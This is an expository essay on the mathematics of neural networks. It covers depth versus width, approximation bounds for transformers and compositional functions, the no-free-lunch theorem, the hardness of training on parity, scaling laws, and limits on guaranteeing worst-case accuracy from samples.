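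The tent map is a simple example of why several layers can be better than one. It sends x to 2x when x is at most ½ and to 2 − 2x when x is between ½ and 1, so its graph from 0 to 1 is a single tent. Two ReLU units compute it as 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

A second copy of the map can take the first copy's output as its input. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first output rises from 0 to 1, so the second output traces a whole tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first output falls back to 0, and the second traces another tent. Each further copy doubles the number of tents. Ten copies use 20 ReLU units, and their graph has 1,024 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer of m units has at most m + 1 pieces, so it needs 1,023 units to match. It needs that many even to keep its error below one half everywhere, as with the zigzag of twelve runs. Twenty copies use 40 units, while a network with one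 hidden layer needs 1,048,575 to match them.

Matus Telgarsky proved a general version of this in 2016. For every large enough L, there is a ReLU network with depth and size of order L² that computes a function that any network with at most L layers and 2ᴸ units approximates with an average error of at least 1/32. In the same year Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a function that a network with two hidden layers of moderate size can approximate, but that a network with one hidden layer can approximate only if its number of units grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The function depends essentially on the input's distance from the origin.

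Nobody needs a machine to compute tents inside tents, but the same trick is useful for ordinary arithmetic. Write Tₖ for k copies of the tent map. Yarotsky uses the formula

x² ≈ x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − Tₖ(x)/4ᵏ,

which has a maximum error of 1/4ᵏ⁺¹. With ten terms this is less than a millionth. The 20 units that compute the ten tent maps are enough if each layer also has a direct connection to the output. One hidden layer would need at least 724 units for the same accuracy, because a straight line can follow a parabola only briefly. Squares also give products, since xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]. In this way Yarotsky's network multiplies its Taylor polynomials by their blending weights.

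Depth reduces the network's size this much only when the target has repeated or layered structure. For the whole class of functions of smoothness s, the lower bound of (1/ε)^(d/(2s)) holds at any depth. Li and colleagues cite results showing that narrow, very deep ReLU networks reach this bound for s = 1. In that case depth halves the exponent, reducing the digit reader from 10⁷⁸⁴ parameters to 10³⁹².

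### Transformers

The universality theorem for transformers does not specify how large they have to be. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for the standard design, a stack of blocks that each contain an attention layer and an ordinary layer. The number of inputs, d, is the number of tokens multiplied by how many numbers represent each token. For smoothness s of at most 1 and a fixed width, on the order of (1/ε)^(d/s) blocks are enough to reach error ε, and at least on the order of (1/ε)^(d/(4s)) are necessary.

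The construction is again a lookup table. It rounds the input to a grid, uses a single attention layer to give each token a code that depends on the whole sequence, and uses the remaining blocks to look up the right output for each code. A passage of 100 tokens, each represented by 1,000 numbers, has 100,000 inputs. At an error of 0.1 and s = 1, even the lower bound is about 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ blocks, apart from constants. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 96 blocks. A model of that size cannot approximate arbitrary smooth functions of text well, so the functions it does approximate well must belong to a much more special class.

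The 2025 survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* is more optimistic. It cites work claiming that transformers escape the curse because they extract features and share parameters across positions. Given the lower bound of He and colleagues, this can be true only for a narrower class of functions. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) analyses one such class, tasks whose answer depends on D features retrieved from the sequence. Attention heads are the parts of an attention layer that draw information from other positions. With enough heads for the D features, the number of parameters needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the sequence's length, but with fewer than D heads it can grow exponentially with that length. The saving therefore depends on a small D and enough heads.

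### Functions built from small parts

A more general way to avoid this problem is to assume that the target is a composition of functions with few inputs each. Tomaso Poggio, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and colleagues analysed this case in 2017. Suppose a function combines its d inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. A deep network with the same tree of connections needs on the order of (d − 1)(1/ε)^(2/s) units. The exponent is 2/s rather than d/s because each part of the function has only two inputs.

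For 784 inputs, the tree has 783 parts in ten levels. If each part's output changes by no more than the larger of the changes in its two inputs, each level adds at most its own error, so an error of 0.01 in each part gives a final error of at most 0.1. With s = 1, each part needs about (1/0.01)² = 10,000 parameters, and the whole network needs about 8 million, compared with 10⁷⁸⁴ for an arbitrary function.

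This calculation depends on how much each part amplifies the errors in its inputs. If each part can double them, the parts must be about a hundred times more accurate, and the total rises to about 80 billion parameters. This is still manageable in a tree, because the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. In a long chain, where each part passes its result to the next, the errors could double hundreds of times. The parts must therefore be small, and errors must not grow too much as they pass from one part to the next.

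The network must also contain the right connections. Poggio and colleagues point to convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image or of the previous layer. These suit a function that combines neighbouring pixels first. A network that connects every unit to all units in the next layer contains many possible trees of connections, so a good network can exist even if its builder does not know which tree is right.

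### The argument from physics

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argue that physics makes the functions people care about much simpler than arbitrary ones. Many physical laws involve only polynomials of low degree, usually between two and four. Objects mostly interact with their neighbours, and the laws have symmetries, so an object looks the same after it moves. Complicated data often result from a sequence of simple steps, which a deep network can undo one at a time.

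A network can use Bayes' rule to infer the cause of an image if it can compute how probable the image is under each possible cause. If the logarithm of that probability is a polynomial of degree two in the image's 784 pixels, it contains 307,720 products of pixels. If only neighbouring pixels interact, including diagonal neighbours, 3,754 products remain. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick showed that four units can multiply two numbers as accurately as desired, so about 15,000 units are enough for each cause.

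The simplicity of physical laws is a good explanation of why some perceptual tasks need only moderately sized networks, but a much weaker one for human intelligence as a whole. Physics determines how light from a face reaches a camera, but no known law gives the probability of a polite reply or a fair settlement as a low-degree polynomial. A device governed by simple physics can also have a complicated relation between its inputs and outputs. A chip that encrypts messages obeys local physical laws, yet changing one letter of a message can scramble the whole output. Physics still suggests that a small network exists for this task, since the chip itself computes the function with a limited number of simple parts.

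The same reasoning applies to the brain, which supports the claim better than the polynomials do. As in the argument for an "AI twin", human behaviour is a composition of what individual neurons do. But each neuron has on average more than a thousand connections, and an arbitrary function of a thousand inputs would bring back the curse of dimensionality. The reasoning therefore holds only if neurons compute fairly simple functions of their inputs. The available evidence is encouraging. David Beniaguev and colleagues reported in 2021 that a network of five to eight layers could reproduce the responses of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Such a network is more complicated than a weighted sum but far smaller than a table of all possible inputs. If real neurons are similar, a network of finite and perhaps feasible size could do what a brain does, though it might need far more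 parameters than the brain has connections.

Behavioural experiments could test for more specific structure. If people combine two inputs into a summary and then use only the summary, any two pairs of inputs with the same summary must be interchangeable in every context. "Bucket" and "pail" have nearly the same meaning, but only "kick the bucket" can mean "die". A model that combines word meanings two at a time would have to treat such phrases as wholes or keep more information about each word. If exceptions of this kind were widespread and involved many inputs at once, they would cast doubt on the assumption of small parts.

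Trained networks provide a more direct test. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998 with about 60,000 parameters, misread only about 1 per cent of new handwritten digits. Reading the digits people actually write therefore needs a far smaller network than the bounds for an arbitrary function of 784 inputs suggest. One reason may be that such images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible images, while the bounds above cover the whole space. Similar success on a wider range of human tasks would show that they too have usable structure. The trained networks would then be direct evidence for the claim, which would largely no longer need the approximation theorems as support.

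Anyone who assumes that human behaviour has compositional structure is assuming something about cognition, but how much depends on the version of the assumption. The weak version is that some stable composition of simple parts produces the behaviour. It does not specify the parts or how they connect, so a builder who accepts it still has no mechanistic model of cognition. A stronger version specifies the composition, for instance that people build the meaning of a sentence from its phrases in a certain order. A builder who designs a network around that version has included part of a mechanistic model. Convolutional networks fall in between. Their local connections can be justified by facts about images alone, but Kunihiko Fukushima modelled their forerunner, the neocognitron of 1980, on findings about the visual cortex.

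## Whether training can find the network from examples

If human tasks break down into small parts, a network of feasible size may exist for them, but training still has to find it. That requires enough examples to distinguish the target function from other candidate functions, and enough computing power to turn those examples into a network. Some target functions need very few examples but an enormous amount of computation.

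### What examples alone can show

Suppose a learner must give a yes-or-no answer for any input of 20 bits, each 0 or 1. It has seen the right answers for exactly half of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, a far larger share than anyone sees of all possible images or sentences. For every function that fits these examples and gives "yes" for a particular new input, another function fits them equally well and differs only in giving "no" for that input. If all functions are equally likely, "yes" and "no" are therefore equally likely too, and the learner's expected error on new inputs is 50 per cent whatever its method. Storing the answers it has seen can reduce its expected error over all inputs to 25 per cent, because it then makes no errors on those it has seen.

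This is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for any number m of possible answers, in which the expected error on new inputs is (m − 1)/m.

The theorem depends on the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. It makes the answer to each input a separate coin toss, so the answers to other inputs don't help predict it. Under the same assumption, a builder who tries several methods on held-out examples and keeps the worst does as well as one who keeps the best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude, more modestly, that no learner working from data alone succeeds on every target, so every such learner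 needs an inductive bias.

The right bias can enormously reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the learner knows that the target is a parity function, which gives "yes" if the number of 1s in a certain subset of the 20 bits is odd. There are 2²⁰ subsets, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong subset remains is less than one in a thousand, so 30 answers usually determine all the others. More generally, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, so a learner can consider a great many candidates with relatively few examples.

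### Whether the bias must come from knowledge of minds

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning algorithms need a model as well as data. By "model" they mean a set of candidate functions, such as all networks of a given design. Choosing that set involves an assumption about the target function, not an account of how a mind computes it. So it doesn't follow that a builder must put knowledge of the mind into a learner before it can match people.

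*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a general preference for simplicity is enough for a wide range of problems. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost all possible data sets are complex. At most about one string of bits in a thousand has a program that is 11 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real data sets compress much better than that, and Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks favour simple functions too. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images whose neighbouring pixels had no special connection. Small convolutional networks trained on these images did well, even though such networks are designed for pictures. They also generated short sequences with language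 models whose parameters were still random, and simple sequences came out exponentially more often than complex ones.

These tests used tables, small images and short sequences, so they do not show that the same preference is strong enough for learning everything people do. But a builder can also find a good bias by trial and error. Goldblum and colleagues consider someone who picks one of 100 million designs by its accuracy on 20,000 held-out examples. With 99 per cent probability, the chosen design's accuracy on further examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of the measured figure. This approach works only if someone has the resources to train all the designs and at least one of them is good.

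Knowledge of a problem often helps training, even when it has nothing to do with minds. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to find the corners of a jagged line from its heights at n evenly spaced points. The solution is to add the heights of a point's two neighbours and subtract twice the height of the point itself, which gives zero wherever the line is straight. With a layer that connects every input to every output, the number of training steps grows at least as fast as n^3.5. With a convolutional layer, which applies the same small calculation everywhere, it grows on the order of n³. When the inputs were also rescaled to remove the correlations between them, the number of steps no longer depended on n. All three versions could represent the solution, but the second and third needed fewer steps to learn it because their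 design used knowledge about lines.

Knowledge of minds is more relevant when the target is a fact about people, such as which jokes an audience will find funny. The simplest function that fits a few hundred rated jokes may differ considerably from the audience's taste. A good theory of humour could rule out many of the wrong functions, but so could more rated jokes. A model of cognition can therefore make up for a shortage of examples, but a builder needs one for that purpose only where nobody can collect enough examples.

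### A network of three units that is hard to train

Even enough examples may be useless if no computer can find a network that fits them in a reasonable time. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) shows that this search can be hard even for a tiny network. The network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit, and each unit compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Deciding whether any choice of weights and thresholds reproduces all the labels in a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP.

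This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed set of weights works. But a method that always solved the problem in polynomial time would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem. Nobody has found such a method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof translates a puzzle called set splitting into training examples. The goal of the puzzle is to divide some items into two parts so that none of the given groups of items lies entirely in one part. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1,2} and {2,3}, one solution puts item 2 in one part and items 1 and 3 in the other.

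The network has one input per item. The training example with all inputs at 0 is labeled "plus", and each example with a single 1 is labeled "minus". Each group also has a plus example, with 1s for exactly its members. In the three-item example, 000, 110 and 011 are plus, and 100, 010 and 001 are minus. Six more training examples, which use three additional inputs, force the network to output "plus" only when both hidden units are on. Each minus example must then switch off at least one hidden unit, and each plus example must leave both on.

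Suppose that 100 and 010 both switch off the same unit. Changing either of the first two bits of 000 to 1 then lowers that unit's sum below its threshold. Changing both lowers the sum further, so 110 also switches the unit off, which its "plus" label rules out. The members of a group therefore cannot all switch off the same unit, and sorting the items by the unit they switch off solves the puzzle. Conversely, every solution of the puzzle provides suitable weights. Here, the sums 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ and −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃, each with a threshold of −½, fit all six examples. A fast training method could therefore be used to split sets quickly.

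However, this result is about the worst case. If NP-complete problems are intractable, every polynomial-time training method fails on some sets of examples, but such sets may be rare in practice, because photographs and sentences are very different from set-splitting problems recast as training examples. The travelling salesman problem is also NP-complete, yet by 2006 David Applegate and colleagues had found the shortest tour through 85,900 points.

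The theorem also applies only if the builder keeps to one small network. Blum and Rivest describe a related case in which a different design removes the difficulty. If the output unit computes the exclusive or of the two hidden units, and inputs may take three values, training is again NP-complete. But the network's output then depends only on the sign of a product of two weighted sums, which expands into a single weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. With 100 inputs, one unit that also receives the roughly 5,000 pairwise products can fit the same examples, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. Tolerating some errors removes the difficulty less reliably. J. Stephen Judd had already proved that for some irregular networks, getting even two-thirds of the examples right is NP-complete.

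### Parity

Parity, which is whether a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, is a stronger case because the usual training method fails on ordinary random examples even though a small network can compute the function. A network with one hidden layer can add up the bits in the subset and apply a zigzag function to the total, which takes about one ReLU per bit. Parity also has the compositional structure that keeps networks small, since a network can take the exclusive or of pairs of bits, then of pairs of the results, and so on.

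Learning the subset takes few examples and little computation. Let vᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives an equation for these unknowns, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three bits, the inputs 110 and 011 have the answer "odd", and 111 has the answer "even". Then v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. The first and last equations give v₃ = 1. The second then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1, so the subset consists of bits 1 and 3.

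Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, does this for any number of bits, d. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) notes that the number of examples it needs is proportional to d and the number of steps to d³. For 30 bits, that is a little over 30 examples and roughly 27,000 steps. Gaussian elimination requires correct labels, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works when a fixed share of the labels is wrong.

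Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to train a neural network on the same task. For inputs of d bits, they used one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, several times as many as parity requires. As d grew, the network became less accurate after a given number of training steps, and at around 30 bits it was still no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

This happens because the gradient hardly depends on the target. Let h(x) be the right answer for the input x, coded as 1 or −1, and let g(x) be the rate at which the network's output for x changes with one of its parameters. If the training error is the squared error averaged over all inputs, h affects the gradient for this parameter only through the average of h(x)g(x). Two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the average of their product is zero. Geometrically, the 2ᵈ parities are perpendicular directions, and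 the average of h(x)g(x) is how far g extends in the direction of h. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these distances for all the parities add up to the squared length of g, so on average each square is only 1/2ᵈ of the total.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add this up over all parameters. The variance of the gradient across possible targets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. With 30 bits, the choice of target typically changes the gradient by at most G/32,768. With 64 bits, the limit is G divided by about 4 billion, while standard single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers to about one part in 17 million. The bound applies to every architecture, so a bigger network does not help.

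This result requires the subset to be large and random. If the builder knew that the subset had only 3 of the 30 bits, there would be 4,060 candidates instead of about a billion, and the bound would allow a usable signal. The proof that training fails also assumes slightly inaccurate gradients, and Kim and Suzuki point out that it holds only for certain maximally unhelpful inaccuracies. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small batches of examples and carefully constructed starting parameters. The construction is the same for every target parity. Parity is therefore an obstacle to the usual training from random starting parameters, but not to every use of gradients.

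Most human tasks are probably easier in this respect. Knowing all but one of the relevant bits reveals nothing about the answer to a parity problem, but a single ear in a photograph makes "cat" more likely, so a network can improve by picking up one clue at a time. Yet a task that combines several unlabelled judgements can resemble parity even if each judgement is easy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k images, each showing one slanted line, and the right answer depended on whether the number of downward-sloping lines was even or odd. Trained on the final answer alone, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers also supplied the slope of each line during training, 2,500 steps were enough.

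### Training on intermediate steps

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) applies the same remedy to parity itself. It divides the task into steps that each combine two bits or two earlier results, and adds the correct result of every step to the training data. It proves that a simple recurrent network can then learn parity with a number of examples and updates that grows only polynomially with d. The gradient argument shows why this is plausible: with 64 bits, the first step has only 2,016 possible pairs, whereas the whole parity has 2⁶⁴ possible subsets.

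They also tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. It learned 32-bit parity easily with the intermediate steps, but learned nothing about the task in more than 2 million updates without them.

During this kind of training the network sees the correct results of earlier steps, but in use it has to rely on its own, so errors can accumulate. But Wies and colleagues showed that the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If computing the parity of 32 bits takes 31 steps, each with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1 per cent of the time.

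Kim and Suzuki proved a stronger result for a one-layer transformer. If it receives the correct earlier steps, it can learn the parity of k chosen bits in a single update. If it builds on its own earlier steps, it needs log₂ k updates, provided that a filter blocks later steps until the earlier ones are informative. In their experiments, with 32 chosen bits out of 64 and 100,000 examples, both methods succeeded. A network trained only on the final answer stayed at chance. Another, trained on the steps but without the correct earlier results or the filter, improved on some steps but never on the final answer.

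All the successful versions were trained with the correct result of every step. Kim and Suzuki also built in a function that turns the average of two bits into their exclusive or, so their proof covers only how the network learns which two positions to combine at each step.

Wies and colleagues prove a much more general theorem. With enough intermediate results in the training data, a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can compute in polynomial time. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn some of these functions from the final answers alone. The intermediate results used in the proof are the outputs of every logic gate in a circuit that computes the function, and anyone who can supply them already has the circuit. For human thought, such a circuit would be close to a mechanistic model of cognition. Wies and colleagues leave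 open to what extent fewer intermediate results would suffice.

Language models have a more readily available source of intermediate steps, because textbooks, proofs and forum posts contain millions of worked solutions. Neither the people who wrote these solutions nor those who train a network on them need a theory of how the mind works. Language models often write out intermediate results before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model added eight-digit numbers with more than 99 per cent accuracy after training on written-out calculations, compared with about 35 per cent without them. But written solutions cover only part of what people do, since nobody writes down the steps by which they recognise a face or notice sarcasm.

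Where written steps are missing, a network can sometimes find useful ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained a language model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it for correct final answers and a set format, without showing it how to reason in that phase. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and it wrote increasingly long chains of thought. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and solved some of the problems from the start. Training therefore had real successes to reward, whereas an untrained network's correct answers on a long parity problem are only lucky guesses.

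### Scaling laws

Despite these hardness results, large networks do train in practice, and their performance improves in a regular way. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this for language models using the loss, which is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude.

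Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind combined parameters and data in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The terms roughly match Bottou and Bousquet's division of errors. E is the loss of the best possible predictor, A/N^α is the approximation error, and B/D^β covers the estimation and optimisation errors together. The table applies the formula to two DeepMind models trained with similar amounts of computation.

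| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla, the smaller model, beat Gopher on most tests. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional computation on larger networks, but according to the new fit, parameters and data should increase in equal proportion.

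The exponents are evidence about the target function. With α = 0.34, halving the approximation error takes about eight times as many parameters. For arbitrary functions with limited slopes and 100,000 inputs, the exponent would be around 1/100,000, and halving the error would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as many. The two figures use different measures of error, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Written language must have a lot of usable structure, and ordinary training must be finding much of it.

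By 2025, the formula covered only part of how developers improved their models. One reason is that the supply of text is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers also use more computation for reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought, which Hoffmann's formula doesn't include. In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to reinforcement learning runs and used them to predict the results of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. These curves describe accuracy rather than loss, and each levels off at a ceiling that depends partly on the training method. *From Approximation to Emergence*, from July 2026, accordingly treats scaling training and scaling computation at the time of use as a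 joint problem.

Scaling laws have passed at least one demanding test. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Aircraft designers get such predictions from aerodynamics, but this one came from measurements without an agreed theory behind them. *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. Without that mechanism, nobody can tell from the curve where the scaling law will stop holding.

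Even fits to existing data can differ. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a published figure, fitted the same formula again and got E = 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model like Chinchilla, the predicted losses from the two fits differ by only about 0.04. For unlimited parameters and data, they differ by 0.13, more than twice the improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla.

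A falling average loss can also hide a complete failure at a particular skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a long parity problem, and that the model can only guess between the two possible answers. Its loss on each of those tokens is log 2, or about 0.69, which adds only 0.00007 to the average, so the curve would look the same whether or not the model could do parity. Conversely, a flat accuracy curve can wrongly suggest that a network will never learn. When Wies and colleagues trained their transformer on parity, its accuracy stayed at chance for a long time, then exceeded 95 per cent soon after it began to rise.

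## Whether the trained network can be guaranteed accurate

A network with a low average error can still be badly wrong on particular inputs. Its worst-case error is the largest error it makes anywhere in the region of possible inputs. The universal approximation theorems establish that, for any given tolerance, some network keeps its worst-case error below that tolerance. But no training method can in general guarantee finding such a network from examples unless the builder knows more about the target function than the examples show.

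### A spike between the samples

Suppose the target function has one input between 0 and 1, and a learner is given its value at 1,000 evenly spaced points. Every value is 0, so the learner predicts 0 everywhere. But three ReLU units can produce a triangular spike that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 between two neighbouring points. If the target contains this spike, the learner's worst-case error is 1. Its average error is the area under the spike, which is only about 0.0005 because the points are about 0.001 apart.

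A better learning algorithm would not help, because the samples would be the same if the spike pointed down to −1 instead. Whatever value the algorithm gives at the tip, it is off by at least 1 for one of these two targets.

With more inputs, there are many more places where a spike could go undetected. If we cut the range of each of ten inputs into ten parts, the region has 10 billion cells. A network of 31 ReLUs can make a spike inside a single cell, much as the bump proof makes a tower over a small rectangle. A learner with a billion samples leaves at least nine-tenths of the cells empty and cannot rule out a spike in any of them. Yet one spike adds less than a ten-billionth to the average error. Using earlier samples to choose later ones doesn't help, because every answer is 0 until a sample lands in the spike.

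Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, calculated how many samples any method needs if it knows only that the target is a ReLU network of a given design. With d inputs, L layers of at most 3d units and coefficients no larger than c, a guaranteed error of at most 1/1024 takes at least

2ᵈ · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For d = 15, L = 7 and c = 2, that is about 10¹⁶⁰, although the target network has only about 11,000 parameters. To achieve a small root-mean-square error instead, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with d.

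The figure is so large partly because the class in this example includes functions with slopes of up to about a trillion, which few real targets have. Limiting the slopes reduces the figure, but it still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the slope in each input is at most 1, a spike of height 0.1 has a base 0.2 wide, so five fit side by side along each input. With 15 inputs, 5¹⁵ spikes fit, or about 30 billion, and a learner that guarantees an error below 0.1 must have a sample in each of those places. For an image of 784 pixels, there are about 10⁵⁴⁸ places.

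Polynomials are also universal approximators, but as Berner and colleagues point out, m samples determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m. A ReLU network can rise in one place and stay at 0 everywhere else, which no polynomial can do. This flexibility lets small networks represent so many functions, but it also means that a network can fit the samples and still have large errors between them.

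Such errors occur in practice even when the function has only one input variable. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 random samples of the smooth function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). The network's average error was 0.0028, but its worst-case error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

### The gap between theory and practice

Even when networks can easily approximate a target function, guaranteeing an accurate result can take an impractical number of samples, as Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) showed in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*. Their result covers functions that, for every n, some network with n nonzero weights approximates to within 1/n², so ten weights are enough for an error of 0.01. With m samples of a function with d inputs, the worst-case error of any method over this class shrinks no faster than about m^(−1/d). Guaranteeing an error of 0.01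 with ten inputs therefore takes on the order of 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ samples.

Replacing 1/n² with a much faster rate does not remove this limit. More layers make the guarantee worse because they allow sharper spikes. For networks with at most three layers and bounded weights, the exponent in this example is −1/15, and the number of samples rises to about 10³⁰. With unlimited layers, the guaranteed error does not shrink like any power of m.

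A small root-mean-square error is much easier to guarantee. If networks can approximate the targets quickly enough, some method achieves an error close to m^(−1/2) from m samples, whatever the number of inputs, so an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 samples. Grohs and Voigtlaender add that such a method might still take impractically long to run. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) extends the analysis to neural operators, which are networks whose inputs and outputs are whole functions.

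Adcock and Dexter (2020) named the gap in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, where they tested whether training reaches the accuracy that approximation theory allows. They took random samples of known functions with various numbers of inputs, including smooth functions and piecewise smooth functions with jumps between the pieces. They trained ReLU networks of many widths and depths on these samples, in both single and double precision.

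The comparison method was compressed sensing, which writes the function as a weighted sum of many polynomials. It assumes that only a few of the weights matter, and finds them by looking for a solution whose weights have a small sum of absolute values.

| | Compressed sensing | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Very smooth functions | Six or seven correct digits | Rarely more than four correct digits |
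| Functions made of constant pieces | Fails to approximate them | Some accuracy, which falls as the number of inputs grows |

The networks were far less accurate on smooth functions than they could be in theory. For a large class of very smooth functions, the theoretical error shrinks exponentially, and double precision allows about 16 digits of accuracy. More training would not have helped much, because the networks often fitted the samples almost as closely as the computer's arithmetic allowed. Networks that were too small stopped improving early, while some that were too large matched the samples but oscillated wildly between them.

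Adcock and Dexter also proved that a suitable network and training procedure can match compressed sensing on smooth functions. The network approximates the polynomials used in compressed sensing, and training only has to find their weights. But like compressed sensing, this network does poorly on functions with jumps. Networks trained in the usual way are somewhat less accurate on smooth functions but work on a wider range of targets.

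These experiments covered one family of networks, and Adcock and Dexter expected some other designs to do better. Four correct digits would be ample for most human tasks, such as judging a face or the tone of a letter. The results matter more for scientific computing, where engineers may need six digits and each sample may require a computationally demanding simulation.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

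In these cases the learner lacks information about the target between the samples. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) identifies a different obstacle, which arises because an algorithm can read only finitely many digits of a number.

Their problem comes from medical imaging. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner takes measurements y of an image x. Apart from noise, y = Ax, where A is a known table of numbers. To save time, the scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the measurements. Compressed sensing picks one by minimising a sum of absolute values, as it does with polynomials. The target function maps the measurements to this image.

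A may contain numbers such as √2, which a computer cannot store exactly as a string of digits, so the training data consist of approximations. For each measurement y on a finite list, the algorithm can obtain A and y to within 2⁻ⁿ, for any n, along with a nearly exact solution to the approximated problem.

For any such data, some network gives an exact solution for every measurement on the list. But Colbrook and colleagues proved that, for any whole numbers K > 2 and L ≥ 1, some class of problems has all the properties in the table. A network is accurate to K digits if its output is within 10⁻ᴷ of an exact solution.

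| Accuracy | Allowed error if K = 3 | What algorithms can do for the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| K digits | 0.001 | No algorithm can produce such a network, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above one half |
| K − 1 digits | 0.01 | Some algorithm can, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough |
| K − 2 digits | 0.1 | Some algorithm can, using only L items of training data |

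The problems in the class are well-conditioned, so the standard measures of sensitivity to small errors do not reveal this limit. The class depends on K and L, so the theorem shows only that three digits are unattainable for some class of problems, not for every imaging problem.

*The extended Smale's 9th problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) developed the underlying method of proof. A problem with two unknowns can illustrate it. Let K = 3. The task is to find non-negative x₁ and x₂ that minimise x₁ + x₂ while satisfying ax₁ + bx₂ = 0.002, where the larger of a and b is ½. If a is larger, the solution is (0.004, 0), because each unit of x₁ adds more to ax₁ + bx₂ than a unit of x₂ does. If b is larger, the solution is (0, 0.004). If they are equal, both of these are solutions, and so is any weighted average of them.

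Suppose that an algorithm reads both a and b as ½, to as many digits as it requests. It must eventually stop reading and give an answer, but a could still be slightly larger or smaller than b, by less than the last digit it read. The two possible solutions are about 0.0057 apart, so no answer is within 0.001 of both. The solutions in the training data do not help, because they solve the approximated problem, in which a and b are equal.

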